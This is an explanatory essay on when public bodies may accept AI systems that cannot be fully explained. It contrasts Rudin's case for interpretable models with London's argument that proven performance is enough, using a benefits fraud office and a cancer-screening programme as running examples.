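# When public bodies may accept AI systems that cannot be fully explained

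## What it means to accept a system that cannot be fully explained

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, read medical scans, direct police patrols and manage traffic. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program builds a model from past cases instead of developers writing every rule by hand. The model is a mathematical procedure that turns facts about a new case into an output, such as a score or a recommendation. Some models are simple enough to read, but others produce outputs that nobody, including the developers, can fully explain. A public body that wants to use such a model has to decide whether to do so without a full explanation, how much risk to accept, and what evidence it wants first.

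### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

A points-based scorecard is one of the simplest models. Suppose a benefits office adds three points to a claim if the declared income differs from the tax record, two if the claimant changed bank accounts in the past three months, and two if the address matches another open claim. Staff check any claim that scores five or more. A claimant with an income mismatch and a new bank account scores five, and an official can tell her that with her old account she would have scored three and her claim would not have been checked. Being able to read the rules does not make them good, but it lets people challenge them. For example, the official can see that the rule on bank accounts will add points to the claims of people who changed accounts because they had just left a violent partner, and can argue for dropping it.

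A neural network receives the same facts in the form of a list of numbers. Each unit in its first layer multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on to the final score. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly making small adjustments until the scores fit the past cases. Even a small network can have thousands of weights, and one that reads images commonly has millions. Anyone with the file and enough time could redo the arithmetic for a single claim, but this would not give them a reason for the score, because a single weight seldom represents a consideration that a person would recognise.

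Interpretability is how well a person can follow the way a model turns its inputs into an output by inspecting the model itself. The scorecard is highly interpretable. The network is much less so, which makes it an opaque system, or "black box". Explainability is how well someone can give a particular audience reasons for an output, including by using other tools. For example, an analyst can run a second program to estimate which facts most affected the output for one claim. If that estimate is sound, a model that nobody can interpret may still be partly explainable.

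Official bodies define explainability and interpretability differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, ties explainability to "how" a system reached a decision and interpretability to "why", meaning what the output signifies to its user. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper by Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues from the Vector Institute in Toronto, reverses this, using interpretability for how the model works inside and explainability for why it gave a particular result. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). They use explainability as the umbrella term and define it as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons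 for a system's behaviour.

Who has to understand a system matters at least as much as which term is used. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) collect several official wordings in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation. One US banking regulator asks whether bank personnel reasonably understand the system. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks whether the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far anyone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A system could easily pass the first test and fail the other two. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, Ward adds that needs vary by role. Developers mostly want to understand the model's overall logic, while end users want to know what happened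 in one case.

These different usages could change what a supplier must deliver under a contract that requires an "interpretable" system. On the Vector Institute's usage, the supplier would have to deliver something like the scorecard. On NIST's, a neural network might be acceptable, because NIST holds that organisations can often deal with risks to interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction. A buyer who leaves the term undefined may not find out which kind of system it bought until a claimant complains.

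### Complexity, secrecy and lack of skill

When officials call a system unexplainable they may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

A model such as a neural network may be too complex to follow, and publishing its weights does not solve this. Training can teach staff to test the system and use explanation tools with care, but it will not enable them to follow how millions of weights produce a decision. The remaining options are to choose a simpler model or to rely on some other kind of evidence.

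A system may also be opaque because the supplier keeps the model secret. Even a scorecard with ten rules is opaque to claimants and to the office using it if the supplier treats the rules as a trade secret. Disclosure solves this, at least in principle, but there can be reasonable grounds for withholding some details. ISO/IEC caution that inappropriate disclosure can breach security, privacy or confidentiality, and publishing a list of fraud indicators would help people evade them. Disclosing the details to an auditor or a court instead of the public partly addresses these concerns.

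The remaining cause is lack of skill. A model may be well documented and simple by a statistician's standards but still incomprehensible to the caseworker who has to act on it. Public bodies can fix this by training staff or hiring people with the right skills. A proposed definition of interpretability on the website of the AI Standards Hub, a British standards initiative, includes a note that people may need training to understand the information they are given.

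A rough way to tell the causes apart is to ask who could understand the model if they had full access and all the training they wanted. If a competent analyst could, the public body has a problem with its contract or staffing, and should not ask anyone to tolerate extra risk because of it. The harder question of whether to accept a system that cannot be fully explained arises only if nobody could. In practice, the causes often occur together. A supplier may finally hand over its files, and the office then discovers that it has no one who can read them, or that they contain a neural network that nobody can fully explain.

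### Two running examples

Two invented settings will recur, because they differ in a way that affects almost every argument about opaque systems.

In the first, a benefits office uses a model to flag claims for fraud checks. Suppose it receives 100,000 claims a year, the model flags 2,000, and investigators find fraud in 600 of those. The office knows that 1,400 people went through a needless check, but not how many of the other 98,000 claims were fraudulent, because no one checked them. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018) describes such systems as a loop in which the results of each action become data for judging and retraining the model. Here, the results cover only the claims that the office investigated. The office could check a random sample of the rest, though this would cost money and distress some honest claimants.

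Even the 600 are uncertain, because whether a wrong figure on a form was fraud or an honest mistake depends on what the claimant intended, which the investigator has to infer. Developers call the recorded answer for a past case its "ground truth", but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) notes under that entry that the recorded value need not match the real one. A model trained on old fraud findings learns what earlier investigators concluded about the people they chose to investigate.

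The second setting is a hospital programme in which a model reads screening images for signs of cancer. A biopsy can confirm or refute a suspicious finding within weeks. If the model misses a tumour, it will usually be found at a later screening round or through symptoms, and the programme can then go back to the original image. This can take years, and some slow tumours never cause trouble and are never found. But the programme usually learns whether the model was right, and the evidence does not depend on the model's own output in the way that a fraud finding does.

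### Risk tolerance, and two ways to raise it

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Residual risk is what remains after an organisation has applied all its safeguards. Risk tolerance is the residual risk that an organisation or regulator is prepared to bear for a given purpose. NIST leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends heavily on the use.

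The body that tolerates a risk is seldom the one harmed by it. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for departments, sorts responses to a risk into avoiding, limiting, transferring and accepting it. For a system with poor accuracy, it suggests that one way to transfer the risk is to tell end users that they must verify the outputs and rely on them at their own risk. In the benefits office, that would move responsibility from the department to the caseworker, but a wrongly flagged claimant would be no better off.

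The toolkit also has a five-step scale of risk appetite, running from "averse" to "eager", with a separate row for transparency and explainability. A department at the averse end avoids projects that carry explainability risk. One that rates itself "open" will take on some of that risk where the benefits outweigh it. The scale does not make clear what the "open" department has agreed to accept, and there are two quite different possibilities.

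A public body that accepts such a system may have agreed to more expected error. Suppose 800 of the people who attend a hospital programme in a year have cancer, and the present arrangement misses 120 of them, a figure that years of records have shown to be steady. To get results in days instead of weeks, the hospital might switch to a system that it knows will miss 140. It would be knowingly accepting 20 more missed cancers a year in exchange for a known gain in speed.

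The hospital may instead have accepted more uncertainty about the error rate. Suppose that, based on a trial elsewhere, a new system is expected to miss 100 cases a year. The trial hospitals used different scanners, and no one can tell whether that matters because no one knows which features of an image the system relies on. The true figure might be 70, or it might be 200. The best estimate is still that the new system is an improvement, but the hospital accepts a greater risk that this estimate is badly wrong.

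These call for different conditions. A hospital that already knows it will miss 140 cancers would learn little from another year of trials; it needs to show that the gain justifies those misses. For a hospital facing a range from 70 to 200, a local trial might show where in that range the number falls, and until then it can keep the rollout small and agree in advance when to stop. The benefits office is in a worse position, because its uncertainty about missed fraud will not shrink with time unless it checks claims that the model did not flag.

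A public body that calls a system riskier because it is opaque should mean that it knows less about the system's errors, unless it has separate evidence that there are more of them. NIST lists inscrutable systems among the things that complicate risk measurement, and states that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. The usual paperwork hides the difference between a high risk and an uncertain one. Under the UK toolkit, teams score likelihood and impact from one to five and multiply the scores. A likelihood of two and an impact of four give eight, whether the likelihood score is based on a decade of records or a guess. The UK government concedes that AI projects lack the historical data for estimating likelihoods.

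An example from Ramachandram and colleagues shows how easily the two readings can be confused. They imagine a diagnostic tool with a 2% error rate and no explanations, and a physician with a 15% error rate who can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate over the tool, which is plausible, though they cite no survey. But the example stipulates the 2% error rate. If patients knew that rate would hold in their own clinic, they would face far fewer errors and have no uncertainty about the tool's accuracy. Their hesitation would then have to rest on something else, such as a belief that a patient is owed a reason. If they hesitate because they doubt the 2%, better testing can address their concern.

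### What a decision-maker can ask for, and who decides

A decision-maker can ask for four main things before accepting a system. The first is an interpretable model, so that staff and outsiders can read the rule it applies. The second is an explanation of each output, which normally comes from an added tool if the model is opaque. The third is evidence from tests, trials and field data of how often the system errs, for whom and under what conditions. The fourth is trained human monitors who review the outputs and have the authority to override them or stop the system.

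A system can meet one of these requests without meeting the others. The benefits office could have a readable scorecard but not know how much fraud it misses, and the hospital could have excellent figures on missed cancers but be unable to tell a patient anything about her own scan. International guidance for insurance supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, treats the requests partly as substitutes. Under this guidance, insurers could keep to simple models, or use complex ones if they also provide explanation tools. If a very complex system is still less explainable than desired, they should consider human oversight and other controls, and document them. Much of the disagreement about opaque systems in public services is over whether such substitution is legitimate.

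A regulator is one of several parties that may do the asking, and it can set terms for a whole class of products. For the hospital, that would be the medical device regulator. The American, Canadian and British device regulators have issued joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning, which Britain's MHRA published as *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). Britain also has a general principle that AI systems should be "appropriately transparent and explainable", and according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), each existing regulator works out what that requires in its own sector.

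The procuring body has its best chance to get information about a system before it signs the contract, when it can still make disclosure and test results a condition of the purchase. It also has to explain how it will use the system because, as NIST observes, the developer often does not know this. In a British department, senior leaders set the risk tolerance, and the UK government advises that the departmental board should sign off the appetite for AI risk. A system for a benefits office often needs no product approval, so those officials may be the only people who judge the risk before the office uses the system on claimants. A court usually becomes involved later, if someone brings a case. It will decide whether the body acted lawfully, including whether it gave any reasons that the law requires, which is a narrower question than whether the risk was worth taking.

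## The view that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models

One view is that a public body should insist on an interpretable model when a decision can seriously harm someone. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she argued that developers should build models that people can read instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, had already called in its *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) for core public agencies, including those responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education, to stop using "black box" systems.

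The two demands differ slightly. The institute used "black box" to mean a system closed to outside scrutiny, according to *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government*, an article on its website. Its post announcing the report, *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, set a minimum requirement that agencies open their systems to public auditing, testing and review. A neural network could meet that minimum but would not satisfy Rudin, who objects to models that are too complicated to follow as well as to secret ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS is secret but, judging by its documentation, probably simple enough to read, so publishing it might satisfy both the institute and Rudin.

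Rudin argues partly that interpretable models help people catch faults before they harm anyone. A model can score well in tests for a bad reason. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that was picking up the word "portable" on the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Such a model could fail when a hospital changed its equipment. If a scorecard gave points for the word "portable", a doctor reading it would object before the hospital used it on a patient. Rudin concedes that an explanation tool would also have exposed this fault. She generally distrusts such tools because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong.

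A readable model also makes it easier to find errors in a single case. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). For a five-item scorecard the chance is about 5%, and the defendant can check all five items. A judge who can read the model also knows what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

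Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She reports that in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance she had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. The rest of the argument depends heavily on this claim, because these advantages might not be worth having if interpretable models made many more mistakes. Researchers can test the claim by building both kinds of model for the same problem.

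### How readable models work

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for a man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it by searching past cases for the list that minimises

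share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also reproduces a scorecard that estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for any arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 on release. It subtracts one point for being 40 or over. Each total corresponds to an estimated risk.

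| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Suppose a man leaves prison at 24 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance. He scores two, which means a 73.1% risk of arrest. If he had left after turning 25, he would have scored one, which means a 50.0% risk. The formula for the risk is 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. Anyone reading the card can see that one birthday makes an implausibly large difference. They can also object that arrests under local ordinances depend partly on how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood.

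A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces the points with curves. Its output is a sum, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ), in which each function g depends on a single input x. The curve for age can fall steeply through the twenties and then level off, with no jump at 25. The developer prints one graph per input, and the reader adds up the heights of the curves. A plain GAM cannot represent combinations, such as a new bank account that matters only if the claimant has also moved house, so some versions add terms for pairs of inputs. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* notes that this structure lets reviewers inspect each term separately and remove any they think are wrong.

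### Why accurate models often have simple rivals

For many problems, many different models do almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film that shows four conflicting views of the same murder. The "Rashomon set" contains all models of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the usual definition, in which a model f belongs to the set if L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε, where L measures error, f* is the best model and ε is the margin. If the best model gets 28% of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes every model of that type that gets up to 29% wrong.

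In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr give conditions under which a Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one, must contain a simple model. They represent every possible model as a point in space, with models that make similar predictions close together, and assume that every complex model has a simple one within a certain distance. If the Rashomon set contains a ball with that distance as its radius, the simple model nearest the ball's centre must also be in the set. A set that contains many such balls without overlap contains at least as many simple models. The argument fails if the set is too small to contain such a ball, or if no simple model is close to the good complex ones.

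*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains why the set is often large for predictions about people. Suppose two benefit claimants have identical records, but only one committed fraud. No model can classify both correctly from those records. A complex model can memorise chance differences like this in past cases, but that does not help it predict new ones. When developers notice this, they switch to simpler models and find that many of them perform about equally well. If a complicated rule determined every outcome exactly, there would be no chance differences to memorise, and the simple models might all do badly. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data as a quick check. If they all score about the same, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking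 for.

Equally accurate models can treat the same person differently. On one set of loan data, Rudin and colleagues found that boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, relied most on an outside credit-risk estimate. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, relied most on how much of their available credit people were using. An applicant could therefore do well under one model and badly under the other. Rudin and colleagues welcome this because it lets the user pick a fairer model without losing accuracy. But it also means a public body cannot justify its choice of model to a rejected applicant by accuracy alone.

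### What the comparisons have found

Most comparisons report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who had the outcome, such as a loan default, above a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

Rudin and colleagues tried seven types of model on loan data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) used Danish students' earlier grades to predict whether they would finish their degrees. Its opaque models included a transformer and an LSTM, neural networks that read a student's record as a sequence.

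| Prediction | Interpretable models (AUC) | Opaque models (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default (Rudin and colleagues) | Two-layer additive model 80.6%; logistic regression 80.1% | Eight-layer neural network 79.2%; boosted trees 78.9%; random forest 75.7% |
| Degree completion (Nielsen and colleagues) | Logistic regression 68.5% | Transformer 69.6%; boosted trees 68.5%; LSTM 67.4% |

The loan scores vary by about two or three points from one test sample to another, so most of these differences mean little. In the Danish data, the transformer's lead of 1.1 points is probably real, since its standard error is about 0.3. That lead is small compared with the roughly four points Denmark would gain by using logistic regression instead of ranking by average grades. Nielsen and colleagues still treat the 1.1 points as a trade-off between performance and transparency, which seems right. Only a weaker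 version of Rudin's claim holds here, which is that interpretable models perform slightly worse.

Results in health care are similar. In *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2024) found that readable models scored 0.2 to 0.9 points below the best opaque ones, even when they used only 2.2% of the available facts about each patient. In criminal justice, the three-rule list had about the same error rates as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. That comparison is weak evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may not be a complex model. Rudin also cites better evidence from other studies, in which simple and complex machine learning models predicted reoffending about equally well.

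Studies that cover many datasets mostly agree. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven generalised additive models with seven common models on 20 tabular datasets (data in rows and columns) and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, though their advantage narrowed over time. The effect of dataset size matters for government because a national benefits agency may well hold millions of records with hundreds of fields.

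In the newest comparison, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues tested their own additive model on 300 datasets, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. For 40 problems, they also removed a region from the training data and tested the model on that region. It lost less accuracy there than LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method. This might help a benefits office that starts to receive claims from a group it has seldom dealt with, although the gaps were artificial and the models predicted quantities, not yes-or-no outcomes. The additive model is also less readable than its name suggests, because it has terms for every pair of inputs, and 20 inputs make 190 pairs.

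Benchmarks may understate how well interpretable models can perform, because they hold the data fixed. When Rudin's team was predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains came from going through the models with power engineers, who spotted faults in the data that the team could then fix. This is one project, described by an advocate of interpretable models, but the same process could plausibly help wherever records are messy.

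### Images, speech and free text

The argument is much weaker for images, speech and free text. Unlike a claimant's age or income in a benefits record, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a scorecard that gave points for the brightness of particular pixels would predict badly and explain nothing. Neural networks do well because they build their own features out of the pixels, but people struggle to read those features. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that very complex networks now dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to how little noise these problems have, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two people with the same record may behave differently. Cancer screening is a mixed case, because an image may not show whether a faint mark is cancer, but a simple model of pixels would still fail.

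For images, Rudin proposes a network with a "prototype" layer. During training, this layer picks out parts of past images that are typical of each category. The network then measures how closely parts of a new image resemble those prototypes, and adds up the weighted similarities to classify the image. In one demonstration, it identified a sparrow by matching its head, throat and feathers to those of earlier sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues derived them from. A radiologist could see which earlier tumour the network was comparing with a new scan. However, the layers that measure similarity are still opaque, so she might not know whether the network had matched the shape of the tumour or the grain that the scanner left in the image.

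Rudin and colleagues would make interpretable models the default for many high-stakes decisions, but would allow an opaque model if it is 100% accurate, if nobody needs a reason for its output, or if there is no practical way to build an interpretable one. They cite lesion detection in medical images as an example of perfect accuracy, which is hard to accept. A screening model that misses 100 of 800 cancers would not qualify under the accuracy exception, and a hospital would have to show that there was no practical way to build an interpretable model that did the job.

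For many tasks, no interpretable model can replace a large language model, which is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. A scorecard cannot summarise a claimant's letter, for example. A public body can still limit what it uses a language model for. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing for the British Parliament, describes systems that split the analysis into stages and prioritise interpretability in the stages that most affect the result. A benefits office could have a language model extract dates and amounts from letters, ask caseworkers to check them against the originals, and use a scorecard to decide which claims to flag. Some risk would remain, because the language model might leave out a sentence about a violent partner, and checking the dates and amounts would not reveal the omission.

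### Building a challenger model

A public body can compare the opaque model on offer with an interpretable one that it builds or commissions for its own problem, without settling the general dispute. Rudin suggested two ways to make this compulsory. A strict rule would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She accepts that the ban could drive companies away from useful work if governments applied it too broadly. She also understands why companies would resist, since few customers would pay a licence fee for a model that consists of three rules.

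For a fair comparison, Rudin and colleagues advise developers to get a baseline from opaque models and then try to match it with recent interpretable algorithms, because decision-tree methods from the 1980s would be too easy to beat. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so an office should try several. They also found that methods that search for very compact models take much longer to train, although this matters little to an office that trains a model once a year. Who runs the comparison matters more, because a supplier has the same incentive as the researchers who, Rudin complains, tune their own methods carefully and their rivals' poorly.

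Both models should be trained on the same past cases and tested on the same cases held out from training. The hospital can use old images whose outcomes it now knows. The benefits office does not know the outcomes of claims it never investigated, so it could have each model score the 100,000 claims from a new year and pick 2,000, then investigate every claim that either model picks.

Suppose the two lists share 1,700 claims, so investigators check 2,300 in all. They find 540 frauds among the shared claims, 60 among the 300 that only the opaque model picked, and 45 among the 300 that only the challenger picked. The opaque model has therefore found 600 frauds and the challenger 585, a gap of 15. The 95% margin of error on that gap is roughly 1.96 × √(60 + 45), or 20, so the opaque model's real advantage could be anywhere from −5 to 35 frauds a year. The office would have to explain why that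 advantage justifies checking 2,000 people when nobody can tell them why they were picked. If a readable screening model missed 20 more cancers a year than an opaque one, the hospital would have a much stronger case for the opaque model. Before seeing the results, either body should decide how large a gap would justify using the opaque model, because it will then have less reason to choose a threshold that favours the model it already wants.

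### Testing whether people can follow the model

Comparing an opaque model with an interpretable alternative is pointless if staff cannot understand the alternative. Billa and colleagues distinguish models that a person can work through as a whole, such as a small decision tree, from models whose parts make sense separately, such as a generalised additive model. Their benchmark used proxies for interpretability, such as the size of a tree, because human judgements are subjective and hard to compare across types of model, but these proxies can mislead. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable than opaque ones.

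A more direct test is to ask people to predict what the model will do. The benefits office could give caseworkers the model and 20 unfamiliar claims, and ask which ones the model would flag. It could then change one fact in each claim and ask whether the result would change. A second group should make the same predictions after seeing only past claims and their results, because experienced staff can often guess an output without understanding the model. If caseworkers who have the model do no better than this group, the model is not interpretable to them, even if it looks simple to a statistician. The office could run the test on several candidate models, since *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that equally accurate GAMs can produce very different graphs.

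Ramachandram and colleagues want standardised tests of how well explanations work for the people who use them. A good test would need to measure more than whether caseworkers can predict the model's output, because a caseworker can apply a scorecard perfectly without noticing that one of its rules is absurd. The office could plant such a rule, for example one that takes points off when a claimant's declared income does not match the tax record, and count how many caseworkers object. If few do, the readable model gives the office little of the protection that Rudin says it offers.

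## The view that proven performance is enough

Sometimes nobody can build a readable system that does the job, and a public body has to choose between an opaque system and its current practice. On a second view, the body should use the opaque system if good trials show that it makes fewer serious errors than the alternatives, and insisting on an explanation as well could lead to deaths. The philosopher Alex John London made a prominent case for this view in 2019, comparing such systems to drugs.

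### The analogy with drugs

London begins with structural engineering, a field in which experts can explain what they do. An engineer knows the loads on a bridge and the strength of its materials, so she can calculate whether it will stand and tell a layperson why it needs another pier. London argues that doctors, who are often expected to meet the same standard, usually cannot, because nobody understands the body as well as engineers understand bridges.

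Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Both treatments were justified by evidence that patients got better.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though most were presumably based on a respectable theory.

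London applies this reasoning to software. If trial results are a better guide than theory for choosing a drug, they should also be a better guide for choosing a diagnostic model. A hospital that prefers a readable model to a more accurate opaque one will miss more disease. London considers a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the missed diagnoses.

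He wants hospitals to trust an opaque model only for the tasks on which it has been tested, just as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the model on several datasets and then run trials on new patients, comparing it with standard care on outcomes that matter to those patients. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

A well-known case seems to count against London's view. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia was more accurate than competing models, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London argues that the network correctly predicted who would die under the care patients usually received, and that the mistake would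 have been to use it to decide who needed care most, which is a different question.

He is right about that, but the case also shows a weakness in relying on tests. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had received intensive care too. Someone had to notice that the model was predicting something other than what the hospital needed to know, and this is easier when the model is readable.

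### Asking for the goal directly

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the example of drugs. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination. If so, public bodies could pursue that goal directly. A benefits office worried about discrimination could compare how often its model wrongly flags people from different groups, without having to interpret the model.

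Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. In a passage quoted in Pedeferri's summary of her paper (2021), she compares giving a causal account of a neural network's output to answering a question by describing how one's neurons are firing.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) share Krishnan's concern with practical ends, but note that measuring the goal directly has a drawback, because standard tests detect failures without explaining where they come from. If the benefits office found that its model wrongly flagged one group twice as often as another, it would know it had to act. To repair the model instead of scrapping it, the office would need some idea of what was causing the difference.

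Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make a narrower argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). They doubt that current explanation tools can help doctors make decisions about individual patients and recommend rigorous validation instead, but they do not reject the tools altogether. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit systems and catch their flaws.

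What would entitle a doctor to believe an output that she cannot explain? Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer that it is enough for the output to come from a process that is right most of the time. They call this "computational reliabilism". Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable:

- Developers have checked its results against known solutions and experimental data.
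- They have examined whether the results reflect core features of the problem or are artefacts of the model.
- Similar systems have a record of success or failure.
- Experts in the field have assessed it.

If software that calculates chemotherapy doses does well on these, a doctor is justified in believing that the dose it gives is right.

Durán and Jongsma do not think that believing a reliable system's prediction settles what a doctor should do. Suppose such a system warns that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction and are trying to be safe. Durán and Jongsma are less clear about whether reliability can be established without transparency. They present their approach as not requiring transparency, but also call transparency "necessary, although not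 sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

### How a model differs from a drug

Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital and every year, but Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that many opaque algorithms change as they receive new information, and that even a reliable one can become outdated. They imagine a model that has learned to treat doubtful scans as serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. This is sensible until the factory closes, but five years later the model is sending people for unnecessary surgery. The error is hard to spot because a patient whose harmless tumour was removed looks the same as one whom surgery cured. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal it.

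The difference between AI models and drugs is partly one of degree. An antibiotic's composition is fixed, but the drug stops working as bacteria become resistant. A manufacturer can also freeze a model, so that hospitals use exactly the version tested in the trial.

It is harder to know where trial results will still apply for an opaque AI system than for a drug. Doctors often have some idea which differences between patients affect a drug, such as how well their kidneys work. With an opaque image reader, nobody may know whether a new scanner affects its accuracy until someone tests it. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

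The analogy is even weaker for the benefits office. A drug trial needs an outcome that researchers can establish independently of the treatment, and the office's fraud findings do not provide one. If the office followed London's argument, it would have to rely on evidence that it may not be able to collect.

### Whether people face a lower standard

A claimant who asks a caseworker why he sent her claim for a fraud check will probably get an answer, but it may not be the real reason. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. It quotes a researcher who thinks lending decisions depend heavily on the first few seconds and on how much the lender likes the applicant. People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards without realising it.

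Zerilli and colleagues therefore see a double standard in a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee. The committee thought it unacceptable to use any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. For safety-critical uses, it wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems even if they were somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that human decision-makers in those fields cannot meet such a standard either, and that the rule could keep better systems out of the places where they would help most.

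Zerilli and colleagues do support a right to an explanation, but only of the kind that people give one another. If Mary stays at home on Saturday, it is useful to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, but not how her brain cells behaved. Similarly, a rejected borrower needs to know the main reasons for the decision, and a list of a network's weights would be useless to him. This position is more demanding than London's, which could accept a system that has excellent results but gives no reasons.

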